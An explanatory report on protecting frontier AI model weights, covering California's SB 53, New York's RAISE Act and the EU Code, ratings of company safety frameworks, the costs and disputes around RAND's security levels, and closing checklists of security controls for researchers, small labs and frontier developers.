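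California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from outsiders and staff. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

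SB 53 doesn't specify any particular control, which gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises security keys for everyone with access to weights risks a fine if it makes an exception, but it would risk much less by promising "appropriate" logins. Developers have to tell the state about a theft of weights only if the theft kills or injures someone. Signatories of the EU Code have five days to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights.

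New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Amendments brought it closer to California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so either law could change. The order contains no security rules for developers.

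The table compares what each source recommends or requires.

| Source | Logins | Computers | Model weights | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 and 2026 | MFA at level 1, security keys at level 2 | Managed devices at level 2, no personal devices at level 3 | Servers only at level 2, two-party approval at level 3 | Voluntary |
| Joint guidance from NSA and others, 2024 | Phishing-resistant MFA | Separate computers for administrators | Isolated storage and two-person control | Voluntary |
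| CISA, 2022 | Phishing-resistant MFA | Not covered | Not covered | Voluntary for companies |
| NIST SP 800-218A and the guideline it extends | MFA | Hardened computers for developers | Least privilege; two-party approval as an option | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | MFA, no shared accounts | No shared devices | A register of copies, authorised people only | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act |
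| EU AI Act | Not specified | Not specified | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Not specified | Not specified | The company explains its own approach | Binding |
| Companies' own frameworks | Varies | Varies | Varies | Self-imposed, but California can fine large developers that break theirs |

None of the binding laws names a specific control. A small lab that trains modest models has no AI-specific security duty under these laws, although its customers, insurers or data protection law may require some security measures.

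### How good are the companies' own promises?

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They checked each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a score, quotations and their reasoning for each criterion.

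Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher by copying one another. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many said only that they "may consider" important steps or would take them "as appropriate", and some weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. Signatories of the EU Code must now explain what they changed and why in a changelog attached to each revision, which should make such changes easier to spot.

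The criteria cover all of a company's risk management, and information security is only one part of one of the four areas, so the scores are not grades for security. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a framework may not reflect what a company does, that they checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. The standard comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so a company that disagrees with that proposal will score badly however carefully it works. Stelling and colleagues published every score and its reasoning, so readers can check individual judgements.

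The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies more broadly. Its AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas, according to Stelling and colleagues, and covers practices as well as frameworks. No company scored above C+ in the December 2025 edition. The index still depends heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute.

Public documents can make a developer's security look better or worse than it is. Anthropic withholds details that could change the assessment either way, and no document from the month before LiteLLM relaxed its publishing rule would have shown that the change was coming. An outside team that tries to break in and publishes at least a summary of what it found gives better evidence than any rating of policies.

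### What the lower levels cost

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe both as security hygiene that most organisations handling sensitive AI techniques could put in place quickly, with little effect on daily work. A 20-person team can move to security keys for about $10,000 in staff time and hardware. Device management and a list of approved extensions cost more, but many companies already have both.

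The lower levels also deal with the attacks that need the least skill. In the 2026 study, experts judged that even amateurs could feasibly break in through exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees, social engineering or tampered software. These routes work because of the defender's mistakes. Most of the publicly known break-ins at AI companies in 2026 exploited such mistakes, so the case for the first two levels doesn't depend on how serious a threat foreign spies are.

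Security starts to need its own department at Level 3, where RAND suggests a team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. Assuming each person costs $300,000 a year, 24 people would cost $7.2 million a year. A company of 2,000 would need 100 people under the 5% rule, while a company of 200 would need the minimum of 24, or 12% of its staff. Anthropic's share is 5.2%, just above RAND's 5%.

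Level 3 also limits how many people can reach the weights. RAND proposes at most 100 people who can run their own code near the weights (with limits on its output), 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy them. Some experts thought weights could never be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. If each account had a 2% chance of being compromised each year, cutting the list from 50 people to 20 would lower the yearly chance that an attacker gets at least one account from 64% to 33%, so the company would still need to require a second approval.

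The experts argued most heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work. Others said that they don't work and severely harm research. RAND's own figures show how hard it is to find a good limit. Its rule of thumb for level 3 is that no more than 1% of the weights' size should leave in a year. It also suggests allowing each of perhaps 50 approved researchers one gigabyte a month. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts and compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could copy the whole model in five months.

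A limit strict enough to close that gap would disrupt research. At level 4, RAND proposes a hardware limit of about 5% of the weights' size a year, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes. Researchers who together take out 100 gigabytes of results a day would use up the year's allowance in 12 hours. Before switching on such a limit, the company would have to redesign how its researchers work, for example by keeping their charts and logs inside the protected system.

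### The dispute over levels 4 and 5

At these levels, the restrictions affect employees' private lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list rules on international travel, duties to report personal relationships, reviews of social media posts, searches when employees leave secure rooms, and remote work only from approved places. Level 5 adds living quarters on site. Level 4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run outside the company's systems. A laboratory whose engineers rely on coding agents would have to run them inside each compartment, which is easier for a company that makes its own agents.

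Compartments may harm research more than any single rule does, because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and at the highest security level people who work in one compartment can't enter another. Protecting insights also means restricting what people do and whom they talk to.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing, especially if whistleblowers have no channel for reports. A researcher who fears a leak investigation may hesitate to report a safety problem, and reviews of publications can delay work that would help other laboratories. RAND puts whistleblower protection at level 2, below the levels where most of the secrecy begins. The drafters of the EU Code thought existing whistleblower law left gaps, and asked the EU's AI Office to open its own reporting channel for AI.

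Some sceptics doubt that the sacrifice would achieve anything. One group of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Another thought that level 3 was already enough against any attacker. RAND takes neither view, and in 2024 it judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

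*AI Security Priorities* gives the sceptics some support. It drew on rankings by more than 20 leaders and experts, and put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance. It also argues that threats from states exceed what any one company can handle. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, as the paper discloses. Irregular does not sell deterrence, so commercial interest does not explain the top result. But specifications for expert attack tests, which ranked second for value for money, are much closer to what the company sells.

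Strong defences can protect a company even when a determined state could beat them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 ordinary level 4 operations a year, but that the strongest can run only a handful at the top level. If a company's defences stop most of the ordinary ones, a government has to use one of its few top-priority operations to get the weights, and it may prefer another target.

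RAND warns against judging an attack by its full price. An unknown flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it, so each further target costs much less. A company therefore can't assume that a $10 million barrier will cost every attacker $10 million. Defences that attackers must beat separately at each company, such as a colleague's approval or a guarded, isolated network, hold up better than those that one stolen tool can defeat everywhere.

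The strongest argument for acting early is that the higher levels require shielded buildings, staff vetting and checks on hardware suppliers, which can take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need level 3 or above in the next several years to begin preparing, even if they don't yet know how far they will go. Planning a building or a vetting programme costs far less than working under level 4 rules and keeps the option open. A company can begin that work now and postpone the travel rules and strict compartments until it has a model that justifies them.

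Postponing level 4 is risky if a company's models improve faster than it can build defenses. But money spent on level 4 while ordinary gaps remain is mostly wasted, because attackers choose the easiest route. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. It recommends that companies finish one level before starting the next, except for measures that take so long they have to run in parallel.

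### Three short lists

The lists below put first the controls that prevent the most common attacks for the least effort. Each builds on the one before.

A lone researcher needs most of levels 1 and 2 and can skip anything that takes a second person:

1. Use a passkey or security key on email, the code host and the cloud account, with a spare, and remove text messages.
2. Set a seven-day package cool-down on the whole computer, block install scripts, and let security fixes through.
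3. Install updates for the browser and operating system within a week, which is also RAND's limit at level 2.
4. Run coding agents in a sandbox or container, with a short-lived token for one repository.
5. Replace permanent keys with short-lived ones where possible, and set a spending cap on every paid service that allows one.
6. Keep rented machines off the public internet and delete them after use.

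A small lab has more accounts than any one person can remember, and people who come and go:

1. List every account, including test, service and personal ones, and require phishing-resistant logins wherever the service allows it.
2. Give staff managed laptops with approved extensions and software that records suspicious behaviour.
3. Let an administrator approve outside applications before they can read work accounts.
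4. Publish software through short-lived credentials, with a person approving each release by touching a security key.
5. Keep unreleased weights on servers and let only a few named people read the files.
6. Confirm every request to reset a login by phone, with a second person's approval for powerful accounts.
7. Rehearse what to do when a key leaks and when someone leaves.

A frontier developer should assume that an attacker will sometimes control an employee's account:

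1. Remove the exceptions to everything on the first two lists, starting with old test systems and suppliers' software.
2. Require a second person's approval, with a fresh touch of a key, for any direct access to weights.
3. Move most research to interfaces that can't return the weights, and measure outgoing data before setting a limit on the total.
4. Choose the few insights worth protecting most and put them in compartments, with a safe way for staff to report concerns.
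5. Give AI agents their own identities and keep complete logs of what they do.
6. Pay outsiders to attack the systems with an employee's credentials, and publish a summary of the results.
7. Start now on secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on hardware suppliers.
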